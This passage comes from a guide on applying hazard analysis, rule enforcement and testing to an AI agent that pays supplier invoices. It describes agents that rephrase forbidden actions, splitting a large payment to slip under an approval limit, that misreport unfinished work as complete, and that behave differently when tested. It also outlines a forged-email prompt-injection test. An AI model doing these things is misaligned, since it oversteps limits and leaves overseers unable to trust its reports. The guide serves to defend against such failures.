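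The missing feedback is a running total for each order. If the payment system received it, the second invoice would bring the total to 8,000 euros and the system would hold the payment. The company could then pay less than 5,000 euros on any order before the manager saw it. A weekly list of orders paid in parts would also reveal the problem, but only after the company had made the payments.

A total for each order doesn't help if the buyer splits the order itself into three. A monthly total for each supplier would catch that, but it would stop payments to many regular suppliers every month. Extra approval requests also make the finance manager more likely to stop opening them, as he imagined in the premortem. Before choosing a rule, the team should use last year's records to count how many extra approvals each version would have required.

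### Adapting STPA to AI

Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, proposed using STPA for software that contains language models. His example was a system that answers questions about military planning orders. Researchers have since adapted parts of the method for AI.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, widened the first step. They analysed a chatbot that recommends hiking trails and considered 20 groups of stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that look after the trails. With help from GPT-4o, now an old model, they turned the groups' values into 145 losses and found 1,159 hazards for less than two dollars, then merged the hazards into 50. They say they would not otherwise have expected the hazard that the chatbot might send people to ecologically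 sensitive areas.

Fifty hazards is still at least five times as many as Leveson and Thomas recommend. Hong and colleagues admit that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and they took only three hazards further. They also worry that developers without safety training may do a more superficial analysis when a model makes it easy. The tool itself can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) looks for these by applying STPA to a language-model tool for hazard analysis.

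Their second change is more useful to the invoice team. The chatbot had almost no controls apart from its prompt, which left little to analyse in the later steps, so they designed new controls first and then looked for unsafe control actions in those. A control could prevent a hazard, make it rarer, make it less likely to cause a loss, or reduce the loss. When they analysed one of these controls, a monitoring dashboard, they realised that nothing ensured anyone would look at it, so they added automatic alerts, a way to reduce false alarms, and a person to check in with the operator every month. The finance team's approval list has the same weakness. The chatbot analysis was a demonstration, however, and the researchers didn't check their hazards against problems that users had actually had.

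Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three very different systems: a warning system for infections in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the four steps worked for all three but needed some changes:

- **Losses and hazards:** They added social harms, such as a loss of privacy or creativity. They drew the system's boundary around activities that people control, such as collecting data, because developers have little control over what a model learns.
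- **Control diagram:** They allowed roles to change. A warning system advises a doctor, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow its warnings, the system controls the doctor.
- **Unsafe control actions:** They kept the four headings. Whether an action was unsafe often depended more on its social setting than on technical timing.
- **Loss scenarios:** They added cases in which an update, retraining or a new use changes what a system can do and the safeguards no longer fit.

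Roles can change in the invoice workflow too. The finance manager formally controls the agent, but if he approves whatever it schedules, the agent in effect decides what the company pays. The team should draw a second diagram for that situation.

The case studies show that an analyst can apply STPA to AI, but they provide less evidence on whether it finds more than other methods would. The lead researcher carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against earlier research and with experts. Rismani and colleagues note that the results depend on the analyst's views, and suggest having several people do the analysis and compare their lists.

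The third adaptation deals directly with agents. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) compare blaming or retraining a person who makes an error with changing the system around them so that mistakes do less harm. They argue that work on AI agents has concentrated on the equivalent of retraining and should pay more attention to the surrounding system.

They also describe "mosaic actions", steps that are harmless on their own but together break a rule. The three payments for shelving fit this description, although nobody planned them. Bellay and colleagues warn that an agent may at first reject a forbidden action, then rephrase it until it seems acceptable. If a 12,000-euro invoice were due and the finance manager were away, the agent might split it into three payments of 4,000 euros.

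One of their remedies is for the agent to consider the combined consequences of all its planned actions. This would help with the shelving only if the agent knew about the earlier payments. Another remedy is to give each agent a smaller task, because an agent with too much text to process can lose track of its safety instructions. But if the invoice team starts a new session for every invoice, the agent won't remember the previous invoice for the same order, so the running total has to come from the company's records.

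Agents can also misreport their own work. Bellay and colleagues describe an agent that reaches the goal of a five-step task after doing only the first and last steps, then reports that it did all five. The finance manager's feedback should therefore come from the payment system or the bank, not from the agent's daily summary. The paper is a short collection of ideas, and the researchers did not test the remedies.

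### An agent's picture of the world

STPA is hardest to apply to an agent in the last step, where the analyst needs to know what each controller treats as true. An engineer can find this in the payment system's design, and the team can ask the finance manager. What the agent treats as true about an invoice depends on its training, its prompt and everything it has read in the session, and no diagram shows how these combine. The team can also ask the agent, but its answer may be wrong.

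Research on STPA has not solved this. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully understand an agent's process model, and none of their cases involved an agent that plans and carries out its own steps. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI controller's process model as the understanding it gained in training, but analyses only human controllers.

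One answer is that the analyst can often do without this knowledge. Hong and colleagues treat the language model as an unreliable component. A limit on the total paid for an order works whatever the agent's reasons for scheduling a payment. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly uses STPA to find constraints that software can enforce on the data passing between an agent's tools. This is the strongest answer for a business team, but it doesn't cover decisions that need judgment. If the agent has to decide whether an email really comes from a supplier, the team must either take that decision away from it or accept that the agent will sometimes be wrong.

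The team can also write down the visible parts of the agent's process model. The guideline by Rismani and colleagues divides a process model into the controller's goal, the actions available to it, the information it receives while working, and its broader understanding of the process. The task specification should contain the first three. These are enough to explain the shelving payments, because the agent never receives the order total. But the agent may have learned to pursue a different goal from the one in the specification. Barrett and colleagues point out that tests may not distinguish between two similar goals. For example, if every test invoice is valid, an agent that aims to pay correct invoices behaves the same in the tests as one that aims to empty the mailbox.

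Other researchers extend the analysis to the model's training. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) argues that the root causes of a model's failures may lie in its data, training or architecture, where nobody can find them just by watching the model work. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps of STPA for controllers that have learned by trial and error. These adaptations suit companies that train their own models, but a finance team that rents a model usually can't inspect how the provider trained it.

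But the team can examine what people assume about the agent. Barrett and colleagues list ways in which a human supervisor's picture of an AI system can be wrong:

- The supervisor overestimates the system and gives it work that it can't do.
- The supervisor underestimates it, so the safeguards are too weak for what it can do.
- Conditions have changed since the tests, and nobody has noticed.

They also warn that people may relax a safeguard after a period without accidents, even though they may just have been lucky. The finance manager could do this by raising the limit to 10,000 euros after three quiet months. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes the constraint that safeguards must always match the model's actual abilities and independence. If they don't, the company must strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The invoice team should therefore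 review its STPA, like its failure table, when the model changes.

### When a small team should use STPA

STPA takes longer to learn than FMEA. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, suggests that an AI company start with one or two people and a single type of threat. He estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks, so a finance team would probably need longer. He also cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. According to the published account, the defects they found had contributed to at least four major incidents that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented. Thomas, who co-wrote that account, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

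A failure table is enough for many tasks, such as coding a cost, where the agent makes one decision and the accountant can check the recorded result and correct most mistakes. STPA is worth the extra effort when several people or programs can act on the same money or records, especially if each relies on another to catch mistakes. It also suits workflows where small actions add up. The invoice team could divide the workflow as it did for the premortems, using only a table for steps 1 to 3 and adding STPA for steps 4 to 6.

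In their guideline, Rismani and colleagues suggest starting with three or four controllers and controlled processes, four or five control actions, and two to five loss scenarios for each unsafe control action. Checking five control actions under four headings makes 20 questions. If each question produced one unsafe control action, the team would have 40 to 100 scenarios to write, which is too many for a small team in one sitting. Mylius recommends following up only the unsafe control actions that could lead to the losses that matter most.

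The half-day version below combines these two suggestions. It is advice, not a tested method.

| Time | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Choose the worst loss and write down the hazards that lead to it | One loss, three hazards |
| 60 minutes | Draw the control diagram and mark missing feedback | Four controllers, five control actions |
| 60 minutes | Ask the four questions about each control action | 20 questions, about three minutes each |
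| 60 minutes | Work out the causes of the most serious unsafe control actions | Five unsafe control actions, two or three causes each |
| 30 minutes | Write a constraint for each of the five and name an owner | One sentence each |

The finance manager, the clerk, the buyer and the person who set up the permissions should all attend. While they draw the diagram, each should say what feedback they actually look at, which may be less than they receive. If time runs short, the team should finish the diagram and analyse fewer causes, because they can often see in the diagram that feedback is missing before anyone has explained how that could do harm.

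A team that chooses only one loss will probably choose one that its own company would suffer. The invoice team would choose L1, the company's money, and its analysis would leave out small suppliers waiting for late payments. A second session could start from L2 and include someone who can speak for the suppliers.

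## Turning findings into limits, tests and a launch decision

The invoice team now has a premortem list, a failure table and a set of unsafe control actions, but it hasn't yet changed its draft. The quickest fix for almost any of these findings is to add a sentence to the agent's prompt, but that is usually also the weakest fix.

### Which remedy to try first

For each serious failure, the team should consider the possible remedies in this order:

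1. Remove the tool or permission that makes the failure possible.
2. Enforce a rule in software outside the agent.
3. Require a person's approval before the action takes effect.
4. Monitor the results and correct them afterwards.
5. Change the wording of the instructions.

An agent that can't edit bank details can't save forged ones, even if it is misled by an email. An enforced rule also works regardless of the agent's reasoning, but only in the cases its author foresaw. A person can recognise other cases, but may be tired or in a hurry. Monitoring starts after the action, so it is little use when the action can't be undone, such as sending an email. Instructions come last because the agent has to apply them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cybersecurity agencies, warns that agents may bypass such instructions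 to reach their goals and may behave differently during tests.

Hospitals rank remedies similarly after accidents. The Minnesota Department of Health classes training and policy changes as weaker actions, which are often necessary but unlikely to be enough alone. It asks for at least one stronger or intermediate action for each cause. *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* (Lan et al., 2025) describes a ranking that puts changes to the system above training and rules. A prompt is roughly an agent's training and policy manual, so the same rule of thumb is useful here.

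The team should still repair bad wording, such as "on request" in step 4. Removing a permission also means that somebody else has to do the work. If 15 suppliers a month change their bank details and each change takes the clerk ten minutes, the safest remedy for the worst failure in the table takes two and a half hours of the clerk's time a month.

### From a loss to a rule that software can check

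Software can't enforce a wish such as "the agent should respect people's privacy". *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, by Doshi and five colleagues, works through the steps for turning such a wish into an enforced rule. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and has tools to list events, change an event and send email. A user enters a noon appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it conflicts with a meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m. and the user agrees. The agent then reveals the appointment in an email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and moving a meeting and emailing its attendees are both part of the agent's job.

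The analysis begins with losses, as in STPA, then turns the losses into requirements and the requirements into rules.

| Loss | Requirement | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Private information leaks | Emails about a change contain only essential details, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | An event's details, and anything derived from them, are private to people who aren't attending; no email may contain data that is private to its recipient |
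| Attendees learn of a change too late | The agent promptly tells all other attendees | One email to every attendee directly follows each change |

The privacy rule bars Bob from receiving any details of the appointment, medical or not, because he isn't attending it, so nobody has to decide which details are sensitive. A second language model that screened outgoing emails might miss the hint in the appointment's title or block a harmless message.

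Software outside the agent would then intercept every tool call and apply rules in four tiers:

- **Block:** refuse what must never happen, such as private data going into an email.
- **Require:** insist on what must happen, such as an email to each attendee after a change.
- **Allow:** let safe actions through without asking, such as the first email to each attendee after a change.
- **Confirm:** ask the user about unclear or high-stakes cases, such as whether an email may include something private.

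A developer could block all email once the agent has listed the user's events, but the agent could then hardly tell anyone about a conflict it had found. A looser rule would hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes, or allow emails that follow an approved template.

The software can apply these rules only if it knows which data is private and which tools send data out. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes such descriptions optional. Doshi and colleagues would require at least three labels: what a tool can do, how confidential its data is, and whether anyone has verified its output. The software could then block private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, and would ask the user when a label is "unsure". A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but a tool from an open marketplace could carry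 false ones.

The researchers checked the design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for one that breaks a rule. Without the four tiers, it quickly found a sequence in which private data reached an outside email. With the tiers, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants.

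This result covers a logical model of one small agent, up to a limited number of steps, and it depends on correct labels. In a working agent, every tool's output ends up in the same context, so it is hard to tell which sentence derives from a private event. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the software that intercepts real tool calls or measured how often it would interrupt people.

### Rules for the invoice agent

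The invoice team can use the four tiers without any formal logic.

| Tier | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The agent can't edit supplier records | Forged bank details |
| Block | The payment system refuses a second payment with the same supplier and invoice number | Double payments |
| Require | Before anyone changes a bank account, the clerk phones the supplier on a number that was on file before the request | Forged bank details |
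| Require | The payment system sends the supplier a standard notice once the payment has any approval it needs | Promises the company may not keep |
| Allow | The agent pays a matched and delivered invoice if the total for the order stays below 5,000 euros | Keeps the manager's list short |
| Confirm | The finance manager approves any payment that brings the total for an order to 5,000 euros or more | Large purchases that the company pays for in parts |

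The rule on order totals depends on earlier payments, so the software has to keep a record of them. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sapien* why a list of permitted tools isn't enough. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week. With only a list of permitted tools, the agent could send any amount to anyone. In Sapien, a system developed at Google, the agent has to look up last week's transactions first and can pay only a sender and an amount that appear there.

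Rules of this kind ruled out 93–95% of the attacks in one set of tests, even assuming the attacker fully controlled the agent. In another set with longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as lists of permitted tools did. The agents still completed almost as many tasks as without rules. In Sapien, a language model writes new rules for every request, because a general assistant can receive any request. The invoice agent has one job, so the team can write its rules once and have a person check them.

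Such rules protect the company only if the agent can't change the records they depend on. A rule like "Pay only the account on file" doesn't work if the agent can edit the file, so the team has to remove that permission first.

"Require" rules are harder to enforce than "block" rules because software that intercepts tool calls can refuse a call but can't make the agent produce one. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that their system does nothing if an agent stops working. The table therefore assigns both required actions to the clerk or the payment system instead of the agent.

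The payment system should also check the limits every time it pays. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent whose company mistakenly gives it a limit of 20,000 dollars. Someone corrects the limit to 10,000 while the agent is negotiating, but the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it commits the company to a price above the new limit. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a worse example, in which a company reviews a procurement agent's broad permissions only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments in the agent's name, while the logs look normal.

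### Preventing a failure and recovering from one

In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues extend their earlier guidance to agents that deal with other organisations. They distinguish controls that prevent a failure, controls that detect a failure and limit the damage, and checks that the other controls work. Recovery matters most once money or data has left the company, because the company can't get it back without the other side's cooperation or a legal dispute. They suggest a clearance period during which people can still cancel a transaction.

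| Failure | Prevention | Recovery | Check on the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's money goes to a fraudster | The agent can't edit records; the clerk phones the supplier | The first payment to a new account waits three working days, and the supplier's old contact receives a notice | Send the clerk a fake request |
| Company pays an invoice twice | The payment system refuses the second payment | The accountant searches each week for equal amounts to the same supplier | Submit an invoice again with a hyphen added to its number |
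| Company pays for a large order in parts without approval | The manager approves on the order total | The manager receives a weekly list of orders paid in parts | Create a test order with three invoices |

The check on double payments would probably reveal a gap, since a simple comparison treats "INV104" and "INV-104" as different invoices. Reid and colleagues present their controls as options for companies, and they did not measure how well each one works.

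Approval prevents failures only while the approver is paying attention. People who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex, and may eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge them. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the agent down or adding reviewers when requests exceed it. They also suggest adding known errors to the requests to see whether the reviewer catches them. The finance manager already approves about ten payments a day. If last year's records show that the rule on order totals would add four more, the team should ask whether he can properly check 14. The team can help him by showing why each payment needs his approval, for example "second invoice for this order, total now 8,000 euros". He also needs the authority to stop the agent, since declining one payment doesn't prevent the next.

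### Turning a table row into a test

If the team has worded a failure mode in terms of records, messages or money, a programmer can turn it into a repeatable test. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* presented RAMPART, a free framework for such tests, along with a tool for questioning a design. RAMPART extends pytest, a common program for testing software written in Python. A test for forged bank details could work like this:

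1. The programmer sets up a test copy of the accounting system with one supplier and a known account number.
2. The test puts a forged email in the mailbox, asking for a new account number.
3. It starts a new session and asks the agent to process the mailbox.
4. It checks whether the account number has changed, or whether a payment to another account is waiting.
5. It repeats this many times and reports the share of safe runs.

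The check in step 4 uses the company's records, not the agent's own report. The team should run this test first with the original permissions, to learn how the agent responds to such emails, and then again with the new rules in place.

Microsoft's *Overview* describes two types of test. An "attack" fails if the agent does something it shouldn't, while a "probe" passes if the agent does something it should. A probe isn't enough to test for double payments. It could make the payment system time out and check that the agent looks up the payment before trying again. But Microsoft's *Behavioral Probe* explains that a probe ends as soon as it detects the expected behaviour, so an agent that looked up the payment and then paid again anyway could pass. The team would need its own check that counts the payments after the agent has finished.

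RAMPART's only ready-made attack so far is prompt injection through material such as emails and documents, so the team would have to build most of the tests for its table. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* describes RAMPART as mainly a framework to which developers add their own connections and data, and reports that Microsoft's incident response team has used it on real incidents. Microsoft recommends turning each red-team finding into a permanent test that runs after every change, so that the team notices if an old weakness returns.

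### Why 80% is a poor pass mark

Microsoft's sample rule requires an action to be safe in at least 80% of runs. An agent that only just met this standard would accept one forged email in five. If a fraudster sent it five such emails, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the fraudster sent 50, each in the name of a different supplier, about ten would succeed.

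A short test makes this worse. One of Microsoft's examples uses five runs and a pass mark of 80%, which would allow one failure. An agent that fails 40% of its runs would still pass that test about one time in three.

The 80% is only an example. According to Microsoft's *pytest Integration*, RAMPART requires every run to be safe by default, and a lower pass mark is meant to show when an agent suddenly gets worse. Microsoft writes on the same page that any unsafe run fails the whole group, which is hard to reconcile with a pass mark of 80%. A team that sets a lower pass mark should check how its version treats one unsafe run in ten.

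For ordinary errors, the team can calculate the mark from the number of failures it is willing to accept:

Pass mark = 1 − (acceptable failures a month ÷ occasions a month)

If the accountant can accept 20 wrong cost codes among 2,000 invoices a month, the pass mark is 99%. The sample mark of 80% would allow 400 wrong codes, which would take 100 hours to correct at 15 minutes each, so it is too low even for one of the mildest failures in the table.

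This formula doesn't work for forged emails, because the attacker decides how many to send. For a failure this severe, the team should rely on a rule that the software enforces, and test that rule. Someone can log in with the agent's credentials and try to change an account number in every way the software offers, such as the edit screen or a file import. The software should refuse each time. The team will learn far more from trying each route once than from another 300 runs of the agent.

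### Deciding whether to launch

Some risk always remains after controls are applied. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, advises organisations to assess this risk. Somebody then has to accept it. Reid and colleagues found that many agents never get beyond experiments because the people who must sign off can't list everything an agent might do. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent's actions until such a list is possible. The invoice team has done this by removing permissions, so its launch decision fits on a page.

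| Failure | What remains | Who accepts it | When to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's money goes to a fraudster | The fraudster may also deceive the clerk by phone | Finance director | After any payment to an account that nobody confirmed |
| Company pays an invoice twice | About one a month, under altered invoice numbers | Finance manager | After the third in a month |
| Agent codes a cost wrongly | Up to 20 a month | Accountant | After the 40th in a month |
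| Agent tries something that a rule forbids | The rule may have a gap | Person who set up the permissions | After the fifth refusal in a day |

Whoever accepts a risk should have authority over the money at stake. The finance manager shouldn't accept the fraud risk alone, because his own approvals are one of the controls. Reid and colleagues also want a named person to answer for the agent as a whole, including its actions and the limits on it.

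The team can approve the launch in stages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and releasing about 1,800 payments a month without human approval doesn't fit that description. For the first month, the agent could prepare every payment and the clerk could release it. If a particular failure never occurred in that month's 2,000 invoices, the upper limit on its rate would be 0.15%, or three a month. The agent could then pay small invoices from long-standing suppliers on its own, and take on more only if the results stayed good.

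A stop condition also requires a way to interrupt or halt the agent, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to have. For the invoice agent, this means withdrawing its credentials and holding the 4 p.m. payment run, because payments it has already scheduled would otherwise still go out. The team should test this before launch and make sure that someone can process the next day's 100 invoices by hand.

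The finance director's approval applies to the workflow as the team analysed it. The launch record should therefore list the changes that reopen the analysis:

| Change | What the team should redo |
|---|---|
| New model or version | Run all the tests again and review the failure table |
| New tool or source of data | Add rows and tests, and update the control diagram |
| Wider permission | Work out the worst misuse and check that a rule prevents it |
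| Higher volume | Recalculate the pass marks and the number of approvals |
| Supplier starts using its own agent | Review every step in which the two agents exchange information |

Higher volume is easy to overlook because the agent itself doesn't change. If the company grew to 6,000 invoices a month, the same error rate would produce 60 wrong cost codes instead of 20, and the finance manager would have at least 30 payments a day to approve. The team should decide in advance what volume will trigger a review of the analysis, such as 3,000 invoices a month.

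The company may not know when a supplier starts using an agent. Reid and colleagues warn that a workflow designed for dealing with people then becomes part of a larger system that no single company controls. For example, a supplier's agent with a target for fast payment might discover that small orders get paid without delay, and start asking buyers to split large ones. The invoice team could ask suppliers to tell them when they automate billing, and watch for sudden changes in the size or number of invoices from each supplier.

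## Using software and language models to help with the analysis

Whenever a change reopens the analysis, the invoice team has to return to its failure table and control diagram, and the people who review them also have other work. Different software tools can help with parts of this by leading a team through a list of questions, checking how a workflow's steps are connected, or looking up past incidents. A team can also ask a language model to draft the whole analysis, which is the easiest option but needs the most checking.

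### Guided sessions

Clarity is a free program that Microsoft released alongside RAMPART in May 2026. It leads a team through a conversation about the problem they want to solve, the solutions they have considered, how the design could fail, and what they have decided. Microsoft gives the example of a team that wants several people to be able to edit a document at once. Clarity asks whether those people need to see each other's cursors or only need to avoid losing work, because the two answers can lead to very different designs. For the invoice agent, a similar question would be whether new bank details have to be in the system within minutes or only before the supplier's next payment. If they can wait until the next payment, the clerk has time to make the change and the agent doesn't need permission to do it.

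For the failure analysis, several AI reviewers examine the design separately, from angles such as security, human factors and daily operations. The team then groups related failures, traces their causes and plans how to handle them. Clarity saves the results as plain text files alongside the project's code and tracks which documents depend on which. If someone rewrites the problem description, Clarity flags the failure analysis as possibly out of date. This would help the invoice team with changes to its own documents, but not with changes that happen without anyone editing a file, such as a provider updating a model or the number of invoices tripling. The team still needs its own list of those changes to watch for.

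Microsoft's announcement includes no evaluation of Clarity, so it is unclear how many real failures the reviewers find or how many of their suggestions are irrelevant. Several reviewers also add less than they seem to if they all run on the same model. Clarity may be a good source of questions, but completing a session is not evidence that a design is safe.

### Checking how the steps are connected

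Some design mistakes are visible in a workflow's code before anyone runs it. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that cost $47,000. A checking step always sent the work back to the analysis step, and nothing ended the loop. Each step was fine on its own, so the software used to build the workflow accepted it.

Their program, APSIS, looks for such mistakes. It translates the code into a diagram of steps, connections and shared data, and labels how each part behaves, such as whether a step can start without a certain input. It then compares the diagram with 12 patterns, called detectors, which cover six kinds of mistake:

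| Kind of mistake | What it could look like in an invoice workflow |
|---|---|
| A step never starts, or a loop never ends | Two steps pass an illegible invoice back and forth |
| One step's output doesn't fit the next step | The payment step expects a number and receives text |
| Work goes to the wrong step or to none | Unmatched invoices go to a step that somebody has renamed |
| Steps overwrite or misread shared data | Two steps update an order's total at once, and one update disappears |
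| A smaller workflow inside a larger one lacks an input | A supplier check starts without the supplier's name |
| A step has tools beyond its role, or approvals come in the wrong order | The step that only distributes work can also make payments |

The fourth kind could make the rule on order totals fail. Suppose two copies of the agent each handle a 4,000-euro invoice for the same shelving at the same moment. Both read a total of zero and write 4,000, so the records show 4,000 euros instead of 8,000 and neither payment goes to the finance manager. The team could easily miss this in its STPA, because the control diagram shows the total but not how the software updates it.

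To test APSIS, Chen and colleagues collected 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks for building agent workflows. From these they built 135 pairs, each with a faulty workflow and its corrected version. APSIS detected 84% of the faulty workflows and wrongly flagged 8% of the corrected ones, typically taking less than a second per workflow. Without the labels for behaviour, it would have detected only half of the faulty workflows. The frameworks' own checks detected none. Three language models detected 77–88% of the faulty workflows, about as many as APSIS, but they also flagged 49–67% of the corrected ones.

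False alarms matter more in practice than in this test, where half the workflows were faulty. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 workflows have such a mistake. APSIS would flag 42 of them and wrongly flag 76 others, so just over a third of its warnings would be right. GPT-5.5, one of the three language models, would flag 40 of them and wrongly flag 513 others, and people would probably soon stop reading its warnings.

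The researchers also chose only mistakes that leave a trace in the diagram, so APSIS would detect a much smaller share of all the ways a workflow can fail. Better evidence that it is useful comes from real projects, where it found 36 mistakes that nobody had reported. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three.

APSIS suits workflows in which a programmer has fixed the connections between steps, even if agents carry out the steps. The invoice agent chooses its own steps, so its code has few connections to check. APSIS also wouldn't flag the agent's permission to edit supplier records, because its detector for excess tools covers only steps that coordinate other agents. APSIS would be more useful if the company later divided the work among several agents.

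### Looking up past incidents

A real incident can suggest details that a general list of failure types leaves out. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that takes a description of an AI product and returns the five most relevant incidents from a collection of 2,034. GPT-4o, now an old model, labels the product and every incident by eight features, such as the technology, the field of use and the intended users. The tool ranks the incidents by how many features they share with the product and how similar the descriptions are. A language model then writes a scenario in which something similar happens to the product, rates its likelihood, harm and urgency, and suggests remedies.

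A useful incident can come from a very different product. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, RiskLens suggested a case in which users of the chatbot service Character.AI could see other people's private conversations. For the same wallet, a search based only on similar wording, which is how the earlier tool Farsight finds incidents, returned a dispute about an image generator's training data.

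Tang and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on 50 products, using GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o chose the incident from RiskLens in 86.2% of 246 pairs. But the researchers had trained the ranking on relevance scores from GPT-4o, so the test partly measured how consistent GPT-4o's judgments were. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is reassuring, but an outsider's judgment would be more convincing.

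The researchers also asked 21 people with AI experience, including graduate students, to draw a plan for assessing a product's risks, use RiskLens, and then revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. One said that the first ratings had been a gut feeling and that the incidents made the ratings easier to defend. However, nobody else rated the plans, and the study had no comparison group. People may like a plan better after spending more time on it, whatever tool they use. RiskLens made people more confident and premortems made people less confident, but neither effect shows that a plan improved.

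One participant pointed out that an incident about missing consent wouldn't apply to a company that already has its users' consent, and two noted that laws differ between countries. Deciding that an incident doesn't apply can still be useful. If the invoice team decides that another company's fraud couldn't happen at its own because a clerk phones every supplier, the team has learned that its protection depends on that call and should test it. For ordinary failures, the company's own records are probably a better source, because companies seldom disclose mistakes such as paying an invoice twice.

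| Tool | What it needs | What it produces | When the invoice team could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A plan, and people to discuss it | Text files with failures, decisions and reasons | After the premortem, to look for missing questions |
| APSIS | Code with fixed connections, in one of six supported frameworks | Warnings that point to a particular step | If it divides the work among several agents |
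| RiskLens | A short product description | Five past incidents, with scenarios and remedies | Before it finishes the failure table |

### How well language models do hazard analysis

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT soon after its release on an STPA of a car's emergency brake and of a system that manages electricity demand. When ChatGPT did the whole analysis from a single request, it missed some of the unsafe control actions that human experts had published for the same systems. When experts reviewed its answer at each step before asking the next question, the result included everything in the published analyses and more, but this took the most time and skill of the arrangements tested. Models have improved greatly since then, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

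The largest recent test comes from the car industry. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from real projects. Safety engineers had analysed the same malfunction, a car producing drive force when it shouldn't, in different traffic situations. Nine models had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, and rate how often the situation occurs, how severe the harm would be, and how easily people could avoid it. A table in the industry's safety standard converts these three ratings into a risk class.

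The models usually identified the people at risk correctly. They did much worse on the chain of events leading to the accident, where no model scored above 0.2 out of 1. The best score for the risk class was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that weights rare and common classes equally. Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules, such as choosing the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. These rules did better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt at rating how easily people could avoid the harm, and better than five of them at assigning the risk class.

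Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made them more likely to dismiss real risks. The engineers had classified many cases as requiring special safety measures. The models wrongly decided that 14.9% of these did not, and the share rose to 41.0% when they explained their reasoning. A careful-sounding explanation is therefore not enough reason to trust a score.

Models also overrated risk. In one case, a car was already slowing down and a person was crossing the road 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that the driver could probably avoid an accident, but the model gave the worst rating for avoidability, which raised the risk by two classes.

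Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better suited to exploring hazards than to rating risks. Their doubts about rating risks are well supported, but the case for using models to explore hazards is weaker because the models scored low on the chain of events. The marking may have been too strict, though. In one example, the engineers' answer mentions a downhill road, but the scenario printed in the paper doesn't mention a slope. The judge, another language model, also compared each answer with a single expert answer, so a different but equally valid description could lose points.

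Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, report much better results on FMEA. They gave language models diagrams of several car systems and asked them to list the parts and signals, then fill in a failure table with scores. Against expert-checked answers, the models were 92% accurate in identifying signals and classifying parts, and 70–90% accurate on severity, occurrence and detection. The models did worse with poorly drawn diagrams and couldn't reliably suggest new ways to detect a failure.

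These figures aren't directly comparable with those from SAFARI, because the tasks and measures differ. The results may differ partly because car parts fail in well-documented ways, while rating a traffic situation takes more judgment. An invoice agent has few documented failure rates and depends heavily on how people behave, so a finance team will probably get results closer to SAFARI's. The nine models in SAFARI are no longer the strongest available. Newer ones may do better, but a team should test them on its own workflow first.

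### Typical faults in a model's draft

A model's draft usually looks finished, which makes its faults easy to miss. It might include a plausible but irrelevant failure, such as the agent using an outdated exchange rate when the company pays only in euros. It might also cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, or propose a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists the last two faults among the hazards of analysis tools built on language models.

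Specific instructions can reduce such faults. The same paper tested 20 requests designed to provoke errors, such as invented sources and overconfident conclusions. With 21 rules written for safety analysis, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. The rules require, for example, evidence for every entry and a testable condition in every constraint. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers wrote both the rules and the marking scheme, and no outside safety engineers checked the results. But the invoice team can easily require the model to name the step and permission behind each failure mode. People can then quickly remove any entry that refers to a permission the agent doesn't have.

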